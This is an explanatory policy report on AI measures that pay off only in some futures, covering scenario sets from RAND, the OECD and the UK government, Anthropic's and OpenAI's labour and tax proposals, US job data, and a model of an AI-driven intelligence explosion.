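# AI policies that matter only in some futures, and when to activate them

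## What is a scenario-dependent measure, and which AI scenarios matter?

A scenario-dependent measure is a public policy that does much good if artificial intelligence (AI) develops in one way and little good, or harm, if it develops in another. An example is a tax on AI use meant to replace lost payroll tax revenue. If AI takes over a large part of paid work, a government that relies on taxing wages will need another source of revenue. If most people keep their jobs, the tax makes a useful tool more expensive without solving a problem. By contrast, hiring government staff who can test AI models is a robust measure, meaning a policy worth its cost in nearly every plausible scenario. Fast progress would give these staff new systems to examine, and even under slow progress they could help ministries buy AI products and write rules for them.

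In planning, a scenario is a coherent description of one way AI and its effects could develop, with or without a probability attached. The measures that depend most on the scenario tend to be large, such as income support for millions of displaced workers, a coordinated slowdown of AI development, or government control of the frontier laboratories (companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable models). The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, expects that no government would take control of a frontier laboratory, even informally, if AI progress slowed, because nobody would feel enough urgency.

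### Adopting, preparing, activating

A government can adopt a scenario-dependent measure now, prepare it for later, or leave it alone. For an emergency benefit for workers who lose their jobs to AI, adopting the measure means putting it into force now and starting payments. Preparing it means putting the necessary law, money and staff in place without paying anyone yet. Parliament passes an act that sets who qualifies and how much they will receive, the finance ministry reserves the funds, and the benefits agency writes and tests its software. Activating the measure means putting the prepared benefit into force.

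Preparation is worthwhile because of lead time, the time between deciding to act and the measure taking effect. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that stronger unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work. A government that has done this work beforehand can start paying within weeks or months of deciding to.

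To know when to decide, a government needs an indicator, which is something officials track to see which scenario is unfolding, such as the unemployment rate or the result of a capability test. A trigger is a stated condition on one or more indicators. It may activate the measure by itself ("payments begin when unemployment has stood above 7 per cent for three months", to invent a figure), or it may only oblige a named person to decide whether to activate it. Either kind can give a false alarm or miss a real one. An ordinary recession could push unemployment past 7 per cent with AI playing no part. Or displacement could be well under way without meeting the condition, because young people who cannot find a first job might stop looking and drop out of the unemployment figures.

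AI developers already use something similar, called if-then commitments. These are promises to take a named action if a named condition is met, such as tightening security if a model turns out to be able to help someone build a biological weapon. Developers publish them in frontier safety frameworks, policies that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that these commitments are attractive because they settle who acts, and how, without requiring anyone to predict when. It also warns that thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

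Two indicators are specific to AI. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. It helps indicate what models can do for their users. AI R&D automation is the share of AI development work that AI systems do themselves, which helps indicate whether the pace of AI progress is about to change.

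### RAND's division

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. They define AGI as AI systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Language models drafted most of their text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They argue that some investments are useful whether such systems arrive in 2030, in 2050 or through a technique nobody uses today. Their examples for governments are deep technical expertise, a first-rate ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capability trends, and forums for international coordination. Because these are institutional capacities rather than bets on a particular technical design, they should remain useful if the design changes.

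The RAND paper contrasts these with "timeline-contingent" strategies, which make sense only if AGI comes soon or only if it comes late. Its example for short timelines is aggressive near-term safety requirements, and its example for long timelines is a wait-and-see approach to workforce policy. The second example shows that doing nothing can also be scenario-dependent. A finance ministry that postpones all work on job displacement has chosen a policy that works well if disruption unfolds over a decade and badly if it takes two years.

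"Scenario-dependent" is broader than RAND's term because scenarios can differ in more than timing. The same models could arrive in two countries in the same year, and one country might lose far more jobs because its firms adopted the models faster or gave them more of the work.

Sarma and colleagues also match kinds of policy to kinds of evidence. Security measures should follow demonstrated capabilities, before any product goes on sale, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Support for research and skills should run continuously, regardless of forecasts. Labour policy can be activated in response to observed displacement, wages and productivity, but the systems for delivering it must be in place before displacement occurs, or workers will go unprotected when they need help.

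The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook for European decision-makers, makes the same distinction. It separates "no-regret" measures, which are needed however AI develops, from "projection-conditional" ones, which become critical mainly if progress continues or accelerates. It lists working out how to tax the value that AI agents create as no-regret, and emergency fiscal measures for a collapse in labour tax revenue as conditional on accelerated progress. So designing a tax may be useful in every scenario even if levying it is useful only in some.

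The label "no-regret" deserves some suspicion, though. The institute also gives it to a programme of European "moonshots" in new AI architectures, which would be very expensive and might produce nothing. The institute's test is whether a measure addresses a need that exists in every projection. That is easier to pass than the test for a robust measure, which must be worth its cost in nearly all projections.

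### The scenario sets now in use

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) is the second set of AI scenarios from the British government's foresight team. It describes five scenarios that differ along six uncertainties: AI capability, who has access to the models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The five scenarios fall into three technological trajectories.

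In both worlds of the first trajectory, progress slows, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Slow Burn, adoption stays limited, job losses stay within certain sectors and roles, and security measures contain most harms. In Open Frontier, AI is no more advanced, but it spreads widely, displaces a considerable number of workers and causes many harms that security measures struggle to contain. In both worlds of the second trajectory, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, humans stay involved in most of that work and new roles appear. In Transformation Economy, firms remove humans from most of that work, displacement is widespread and profits largely flow abroad. In Take-Off, the only world in the third trajectory, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, displacement spreads, and developers in a race neglect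 the safety of systems that do not reliably act as intended.

For the first edition, in 2023, the office's team took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 possible worlds. It removed the incoherent ones, kept 13, and asked experts to vote for the five most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition adjusts that framework and adds labour displacement as a separate uncertainty. The worlds are meant to contrast with one another, and the office treats estimating their likelihood as outside its scope. It also leaves British government action out of every world so that officials can test a proposed policy in each.

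The scenarios of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are narrower because they cover only capability. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four. If progress stalls, the systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025: they quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but they need much prompting and checking. The paper compares this with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. If progress slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If progress continues, AI performs many professional tasks that would take a person a month, under general direction. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people across most or all capabilities and can revise its own broad goals as circumstances change.

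Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence is too weak to discount any of the four scenarios. The experts they consulted agreed, and expressed low confidence in their own ability to predict. But the evidence stops at October 2025, and part of the paper is out of date. In its example of a stall, AI levels off at software tasks of about four hours, at a 50 per cent success rate. The Government Office for Science reports that by February 2026 the comparable figure from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, was 12 hours. It adds that the figure covers one kind of task at partial reliability and does not carry over to work in general. A stall remains possible, but it would now begin from a higher level than in the OECD paper's example.

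Members of the writing team of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the OECD scenarios. The report's 2026 edition calls the difficulty created by such a wide range of scenarios the "evidence dilemma". As Xavier (2026) summarises it in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, a government that acts too early may lock in weak or badly aimed rules, while one that waits for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Xavier concludes that public institutions need arrangements they can use under slower, continued or accelerated progress.

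The newest set of scenarios concerns the economy. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a model of the US economy in 2030. The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks that AI may speed up, take over, leave alone or add to. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents three scenarios from this model.

| Scenario | US GDP in 2030 | Gain over an economy without AI | Share of GDP going to workers | Pay of knowledge workers |
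|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% | 59.4% | Little affected |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% | 56.1% | Roughly flat |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% | 45.2% | Falls by more than 10% |

The modest scenario resembles the arrival of the internet. In the substantial scenario, AI could do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of it without AI, and unemployment stays within its historical range. The extreme scenario probably requires self-improving AI and quick adoption. In that scenario, economic growth reaches 15 per cent a year, and unemployment rises above that of a typical recession.

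Multiplying the output in each row by the workers' share gives a total of about $20 trillion for workers in all three scenarios. Nearly all of the additional $10 trillion of output in the extreme scenario, compared with the modest one, goes to the owners of capital. On these figures, the payroll-tax base does not collapse by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, but it stops growing with the economy at a time when many more people are out of work.

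Anthropic does not assign probabilities to its scenarios. It surveyed almost 11,000 Americans in August, and the typical respondent's answers implied an outcome close to the substantial scenario, while about a tenth held views in line with the extreme one. These results measure public expectations rather than the likelihood of each scenario. The model also leaves out policy responses, business cycles, financial disruption, catastrophic risks and very capable robots. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. Several of these objections remain unresolved, and Anthropic sells the technology whose effects it is modelling. The figures are best read as an illustration of what certain assumptions imply.

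### Four families

The sets look different on the page, but most of the variation comes from three disagreements that Sarma and colleagues identify among forecasters.

One way AI scenarios differ is in how capable AI becomes. Some researchers expect current methods to reach human level in all areas with more computing power and modest improvements, while others expect these methods to hit limits that only a new idea would remove. The OECD's scenarios differ mainly in this respect.

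Another uncertainty is how quickly firms will adopt AI. A firm has to reorganise its work, satisfy its lawyers and trust the output before a capable model affects how many people it employs, and economists disagree on whether that takes a few years or a few decades. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same technology but very different numbers of displaced workers because adoption differs. Job losses also depend on whether firms use AI to assist people or to replace them, which is why the Government Office for Science now treats displacement and adoption as separate uncertainties.

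AI progress could also accelerate if each generation of models does more of the work of building the next. The evidence available to Hobbs and colleagues was contradictory. In several trials, coding assistants made software developers roughly 26 to 30 per cent faster, but in another they slowed experienced developers by about 20 per cent. Those trials tested tools from 2025 and earlier, which later models have surpassed. Sarma and colleagues raise a doubt that also applies to newer tools. Progress may get harder as it goes on, so more automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace. High automation of AI R&D is therefore a reason to check for acceleration, but it doesn't prove that progress is accelerating.

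These differences produce four families of scenarios. In a stall, the best models stop improving much, though the use of existing ones still spreads. In gradual change, capability and use both grow slowly enough that labour markets and public institutions adjust by ordinary means. In large-scale job displacement, paid work disappears faster than people can find new jobs. In AI-accelerated AI research, AI does so much of AI development that progress speeds up. The last two can occur together.

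| Family | Government Office for Science | Hobbs and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Slow Burn is nearest | Progress Stalls | No equivalent |
| Gradual change | Augmented Growth | Progress Slows; Progress Continues, if labour markets adapt | Modest; substantial |
| Large-scale job displacement | Transformation Economy; Take-Off; in part Open Frontier | Progress Continues or Accelerates, if they do not | Extreme |
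| AI-accelerated AI research | Take-Off | Progress Accelerates | Extreme |

The fit is imperfect in places. The British set contains no true plateau, since even its slowest scenarios allow for some gains. Open Frontier combines slowing AI progress with considerable job losses, so a planner cannot infer from disappointing new models that workers are safe. Conversely, Sarma and colleagues describe a case in which capability advances rapidly inside laboratories while the wider economy barely changes, and outsiders see little of it until a company decides to release a product. Planners could not detect that advance from unemployment statistics.

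### Why a planner cannot back one scenario

Forecasts differ by decades, so a government cannot rely on them to choose which family of scenarios to prepare for. The most recent large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite dates from 2023, before most of the progress that now worries governments. It gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey. For the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to deploy those machines, it gave 2116. In early 2026, RAND reported that prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. Some heads of frontier laboratories named dates between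 2026 and 2029.

Part of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives even odds of a "minimal" AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later, according to statements collected by the appliedAI Institute. He is answering a different question from the one about the full automation of labour. Even when the definition is the same, framing the question differently moves the median forecast by ten to fifteen years. But Sarma and colleagues find real disagreement beyond these effects, with people who have similar training and work in the same organisation drawing very different conclusions from the same data.

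There is also no track record that shows which forecasters to trust. An older analysis of 95 predictions about the arrival of human-level AI, cited in the RAND paper, found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. The record is better on shorter-term questions, though forecasts have tended to be too cautious. In a forecasting experiment between 2021 and 2023, both AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with proven records on other subjects) underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests. Sarma and colleagues therefore give much weight to the general shift towards earlier dates and little to any particular year. That seems right, and it gives planners a reason to take fast scenarios seriously while still preparing for slow ones.

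Some institutions publish probabilities. The appliedAI Institute puts the chance of a plateau over the next three years at 5 per cent, continued progress at 50 per cent and accelerated progress at 45 per cent. Hobbs and colleagues, using evidence from a few months earlier, would not discount a plateau. Even a minister who fully accepted the institute's numbers would face nearly even odds between continued and accelerated progress, which call for different measures, and her best single guess would have a 50 per cent chance of being wrong.

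British pandemic planning shows the risk of preparing for the wrong scenario. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the government prepared for it. COVID-19 spread through people without symptoms, which the influenza plans had not anticipated, and Mengesha and colleagues judge that this made the response ineffective. They conclude more generally that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to unfold as planners described it, so an investment that is useful only if it does is a poor one. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

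The Government Office for Science expects the future to mix elements of its five scenarios, and perhaps to move from one to another. In a tentative first comparison of their own collection of AI crises with those scenarios, Mengesha and colleagues found that every crisis could occur in at least two of them, although most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

The remaining option, waiting until the evidence shows which scenario is right, fails in the fast scenarios because measures take too long to prepare. Sarma and colleagues argue that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, the most consequential decisions will fall due before anyone has settled the disputes about capability, adoption and research speed. They point to defence planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would matter enormously, without first agreeing on its probability.

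The comparison can be pushed too far. The RAND paper concedes that a vivid enough catastrophe will justify almost any precaution, and money a government spends on one imagined future is unavailable for present needs. The paper also concedes that on the shortest timelines, much of the preparation it recommends would not be ready in time. A government that believes in those timelines should favour measures it can carry out quickly.

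## Which measures make sense only if AI displaces many workers?

Universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, is the clearest example besides a tax to replace lost payroll revenue. Other measures, such as unemployment insurance, already exist and would only have to grow. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) arranges both kinds of measure by three levels of US unemployment: about 5 per cent, about 10 per cent, and above historical peaks.

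OpenAI published its own proposals in April. Both companies have a financial interest in the subject and would lose revenue if governments taxed the use of AI, so it matters which measures they want early, which they leave until late, and who would pay.

### Three levels of unemployment

Whether or not AI displaces many workers, Anthropic wants the government to collect better data on AI use and jobs, set up a small unit to interpret the data, and modernise the computer systems that pay unemployment insurance.

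At 5 per cent unemployment the labour market looks healthy, but people may have to change jobs faster than they can manage, so most of the measures help them switch. Wage insurance tops up the pay of someone who loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. For example, if a worker's pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000, a scheme that covers half the loss would pay $10,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites US evidence that wage insurance pays for itself, because people return to work sooner, draw less unemployment insurance and pay more tax, but adds that Canadian and German studies are less encouraging.

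Retention credits would cut a firm's taxes for several years if it adopts AI and moves its staff into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. Anthropic also proposes training grants linked to particular employers, better job-matching services and easier entry into licensed occupations. These measures belong at this level because they work only if there are vacancies, such as electrician jobs for an insurance clerk who retrains as one.

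At 10 per cent, income support becomes the priority. Unemployment insurance would last longer automatically, under one rule for every state, whereas the existing federal extension can start late and unevenly. Critics usually object that longer benefits discourage people from looking for work, but Anthropic cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which extended benefits had little such effect and helped families keep up essential spending. Jobs were scarce in both periods, so the studies support longer benefits in a slump but not necessarily at other times.

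At this level, "basic needs relief" would make monthly payments to people who have used up their insurance or have searched for a first job without success. Anthropic would also support rules and incentives that make firms replace workers more slowly, provided they apply to every firm, since a company that holds back alone loses business to its rivals. These rules would limit how firms use AI but leave developers free to build better models.

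If unemployment rose above historical peaks, many people would be out of work for years while the economy produced more than ever. Benefits based on former wages would become hard to defend, because a former lawyer would receive more than a former cashier for years even though neither expected to return to their old job. Anthropic would gradually move everyone towards the same basic payment, which could later become a universal basic income. It would also spend more public money on jobs such as teaching and care. To fund these measures, it lists higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as options to research, not yet as recommendations. It doesn't specify an unemployment rate at which these measures should start, so a government facing 15 per cent unemployment could not tell whether it had reached that point.

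### Why capital accounts come first

Anthropic's main proposal at 5 per cent, wider access to investment accounts, is the one that would help least in a sudden crisis. The US government already opens these accounts for children at birth. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and eventually to everyone of working age. Holders could withdraw money to retrain or move for a job.

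Anthropic would start the accounts soonest because they need time to grow. At a return of 5 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes $1,158 after three years and $2,653 after twenty. If a government waited for mass unemployment before opening the accounts, they would be nearly empty when people needed the money. The accounts are therefore best suited to displacement that comes slowly. If it arrives within three years, they will hold little more than the government paid in, and Anthropic accepts that people would have to rely on income support. If it never arrives, people will still have some savings, so the accounts are closer to being a robust measure than most others on the list. Whether they are worth their cost depends on how much the government pays in, and Anthropic does not propose an amount.

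Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, notes that the accounts can currently hold only index funds. The company would like to add stakes in AI companies. If AI takes over much paid work, those companies will probably gain value just as wages fall, so the shares would act as insurance. They would also bring AI companies new shareholders. According to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a country with many small AI shareholders might be less willing to tax AI profits later.

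### Measures that could become harmful

Mass unemployment could be a temporary shock or a lasting fall in demand for human work. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock would make a lasting fall worse, because they tie income more closely to employment when society may need to loosen that tie. It therefore expects some of the tools for the two lower levels of unemployment to be phased out if unemployment climbs towards the highest level.

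Retention credits look like the clearest candidate. In a temporary shock, they keep an experienced worker at a firm that will soon need her again and spare both of them a search. If the firm will never need her again, the government pays year after year for a job that produces little. Her income still depends on keeping that job, and people without jobs get nothing.

Wage insurance pays only people who have found new work. Yet Anthropic would make it more generous above historical peaks, with higher caps and longer payments. That could help if many jobs remain but pay poorly, but it is hard to reconcile with the aim of separating income from work.

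Timing a phase-out is also difficult. A 10 per cent unemployment rate does not show whether the shock is temporary or lasting, and firms that receive a credit will argue for keeping it. An end date in the original law would at least force legislators to reconsider the credit.

### Anthropic's earlier list and OpenAI's proposals

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorted nine policy ideas from outside experts into three groups of scenarios. Anthropic did not present the ideas as its own positions and gave no unemployment figures for the scenarios. For nearly all scenarios, the paper listed subsidies for on-the-job training, tax relief for retraining, the closing of corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for data centres and power lines, which would benefit Anthropic directly. For moderate disruption, it listed aid for displaced workers and taxes on computing power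 or tokens (the small units of text in which developers measure and sell AI use). For fast-moving scenarios, it listed sovereign wealth funds, value-added tax and a low-rate tax on business wealth.

In 2025, taxes on AI use were meant for scenarios of moderate disruption, but the 2026 framework includes them only for disruption above historical peaks. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that such taxes would reduce its revenue and profit, so the delay benefits it, although there are also sound economic reasons to wait. Public stakes in AI have instead moved earlier. In 2025 they were an idea for fast-moving scenarios, and now the capital accounts would hold them from the start.

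Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning's proposed "Automation Adjustment Assistance" programme for displaced workers deserves more attention than it gets. It could start at about $700 million a year, the scale of an existing scheme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, and grow or shrink with displacement. Running a small programme early would give officials practice and working software. The economist Karen Dynan and colleagues also favour a limited scheme of this type, together with public purchases of shares, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI.

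OpenAI's proposals are looser. The company calls them "intentionally early and exploratory" on its introductory page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), the full paper suggests higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and on corporate income, as well as "taxes related to automated labor". The Decoder reports that OpenAI also proposes a public fund that would pay the proceeds of AI growth to citizens, and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay.

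The part of OpenAI's proposal closest to Anthropic's framework is an automatic safety net. As Quartz describes it, income support, wage insurance and cash payments would begin without a new law once job losses linked to AI passed set limits, and would end as the labour market recovered. Anthropic's framework would respond to total unemployment, whatever the cause. OpenAI's version would ignore an ordinary recession, but someone would have to decide which job losses AI had caused, which researchers cannot yet do reliably. And because the payments would end only with a recovery, a permanent fall in demand for labour would make the emergency programme permanent, with no plan to fund or adapt it.

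Some critics reject OpenAI's ideas entirely. According to the headline of a report by Goldman (2026), they call the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", meaning a way to talk about sharing wealth while avoiding rules on AI itself. OpenAI says the paper is a starting point for others to challenge.

### Replacing the tax on wages

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). In a longer technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the two economists work out what could replace that revenue. Anton Korinek held an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council when they wrote, though Anthropic had no say in the analysis. Anthropic has since announced that he is joining its economic research team.

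A tax on wages raises less when workers receive a smaller share of national income. If they receive 60 per cent, a 25 per cent tax on wages raises 15 per cent of national income. If their share falls to 20 per cent, the same tax raises 5 per cent. Raising the rate helps only up to a point, because the tax can't raise more than workers earn.

Korinek and Lockwood would shift the tax burden to consumption. Under a 25 per cent sales tax, a worker who earns $125 can buy goods that cost $100 before tax, just as if the government had taken 20 per cent of her wage. A shareholder who spends $125 of his savings can also buy only $100 worth, although a wage tax would not have affected him. A constant consumption tax at rate *t* therefore has the same effect as a wage tax and a one-off levy on existing wealth, both at a rate of *t*/(1+*t*). The consumption tax does not discourage new investment, because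 people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later.

Korinek and Lockwood's view of AI taxes follows from this. A token tax is a consumption tax when a household pays it on its chatbot, but when a factory pays it, the tax raises the cost of production, and with it the cost of everything the factory sells. They would therefore exempt business use. That exemption would matter to Anthropic, because much of its revenue presumably comes from business use. Windfall Trust cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue comes from its API, which programmers use to build AI models into their own software.

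A tax on computing hardware or robots falls on investment. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing computing power now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They would reserve such taxes mainly for a much more speculative scenario in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly all they earn, leaving little human income or spending to tax. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on those systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent. The best rate is lower when people are more patient, because they are more willing to let the capital grow before taxing it.

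Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz developed an exception. While human labour is still valuable, a robot tax can push inventors towards technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. Once labour has lost most of its value, the tax no longer has this effect. It could therefore be useful before mass displacement, pointless or harmful during it, and useful again if AI systems came to own most of the economy.

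The standard objection to consumption taxes is that poorer households spend more of their income and so pay a larger share of it in tax. Korinek and Lockwood reply that a government can tax the difference between each person's income and savings at progressive rates, and can return the revenue as benefits. The change may also be less drastic than it sounds, because income taxes that exempt retirement savings already work partly like consumption taxes, and 37 of the 38 OECD countries have a value-added tax. The United States is the exception and would need longer to prepare.

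### Who gains and who pays

The same measure can move money in different directions depending on how many people still work.

| Measure | Under gradual change | Under mass displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI use | AI customers pay through higher prices, including workers who use AI as a tool, and developers lose sales. A few workers whose tasks AI could do keep them longer. | Customers and AI companies' owners pay out of a much larger AI sector. Displaced workers gain if the revenue funds their benefits. |
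| Retention credits | Taxpayers pay. Employers gain, including those that would have kept their staff anyway. | Taxpayers pay far more. Existing employees gain, while new entrants and the unemployed do not. |
| Universal basic income | Workers pay most of the cost through tax and receive part of it back. People with little or no income gain. | People without wages gain. Owners of capital pay if the government has changed the tax system, and otherwise the remaining workers do. |

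The tax rate needed to fund a basic income depends heavily on what is taxed. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. In each of the three scenarios for 2030 that Anthropic published in September, workers earn a total of about $20 trillion. A tax on wages alone would therefore have to take 16 per cent of all pay, and in the extreme scenario fewer workers would be paying it. A tax spread over the whole economy would have to take 9.5 per cent of output in the modest scenario and 7.3 per cent in the extreme one.

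Anthropic concedes that retention credits can keep unproductive firms alive and attract fraud. Windfall Trust adds that the credits protect people who already have jobs, when the first sign of displacement may be that firms stop hiring. It also objects that the government would pay for nearly everything in the framework, and that Anthropic has not promised to give the public any of its shares. Anthropic replies that it is willing to help fund the measures, and it has committed $350 million to policy research and a fellowship programme. That sum is half the annual cost of the small assistance programme that Mittal and Manning describe, and little of it would replace lost wages.

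Brookings argues that the popular proposals solve different problems. Some slow automation, some replace income temporarily, and some distribute wealth without helping anyone find good work. A government that chose only basic income would still have to deal with towns that had lost their main employers. Anthropic agrees that money is not enough but says it focuses on income because that problem is easier to solve.

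### What the US labour market shows so far

US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and the workforce shrank by 178,000. The workforce shrank by about 1.04 million over twelve months, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*.

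There is little sign so far that these people have given up looking for work. The number of people outside the workforce who want a job fell by 547,000 in November, and economists say the workforce likely shrank because of retirements and tighter immigration. The Standard's *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4.0%* (2026) reports that first claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest in more than 57 years and that there were slightly more vacancies than unemployed people. It also describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market.

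*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on young workers. The Stanford economists track 3.5 to 5 million employees a month using records from ADP, a payroll company, and rank occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

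Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent. The decline among young workers comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where people use it to assist their own work.

Economists still disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap remains when they account for occupations' exposure to interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. They also acknowledge doubts that are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records. They call their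 results descriptive and don't claim to have estimated a causal effect.

Other research is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites studies from the United States and Britain that find less hiring of young people in exposed jobs. But the payments company Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs found that total and early-career staff grew 10 to 12 per cent more at firms that use AI heavily than at similar firms. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard object that growing firms may simply buy more of everything, including AI. Several earlier studies found no widespread job losses in exposed occupations, and the Stanford economists agree on that point.

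All this most resembles Anthropic's 5 per cent level, with unemployment lower than the label suggests and the strain falling on people starting their careers. Several measures at that level would not help them, such as retention credits, which protect people who already have jobs, and wage insurance, which helps people who have lost one. Training grants and capital accounts could reach young people, but the accounts would hold very little for years. Within the framework, only basic needs relief would pay an income to someone still looking for a first job, and Anthropic reserves it for 10 per cent unemployment.

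## Which measures make sense only if AI progress becomes very fast, or stalls?

Wage insurance and basic income help people cope with AI's effects on the labour market, but they don't change the speed of AI development. If AI systems took over most AI research and progress accelerated sharply, a government might have only weeks to judge each new generation of models. Proposals for that case would slow or stop development or put it under state control, and several would be expensive mistakes if progress turned out to be gradual. If progress stalled, many of these proposals would serve no purpose, and investment that now depends on AI continuing to improve could fall.

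### How likely is an intelligence explosion?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They expect AI to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it. They consider an explosion possible, on evidence they call preliminary and mixed, but don't estimate its probability.

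The argument starts with the size of the potential AI workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while frontier companies now employ thousands. This estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of ten, and it assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's.

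Adding researchers does not guarantee that progress will accelerate, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and later ones take more effort. Chan and colleagues express the balance between added research capacity and rising difficulty as *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, each improvement in AI adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires, so progress speeds up. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace stays constant, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

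In their model of full automation, the growth rate of software quality, *A*, is proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β. Here λ measures how much extra research labour helps, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ/β. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. At these values, a 4.5-month doubling would be followed by one that takes 3.4 months, then one that takes 2.6, and so on. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of advances at today's pace would take five weeks.

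The calculation is uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the plausible range for *r* extends below 1. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. The model leaves out experiments, which also need computing power. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, and nobody has direct evidence on how much that would slow progress. Other omissions bias the calculation against an explosion, since most estimates of *r* ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run.

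Chan and colleagues think that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion in AI progress, though newer systems are probably approaching it. This is a good reason to measure the gains closely, but only a weak one to halt research now.

### What governments would have to prepare

Explosive AI progress would move faster than ordinary lawmaking, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They start with getting governments better information, because companies use their newest models internally before selling them, and an acceleration could start without officials knowing. Existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

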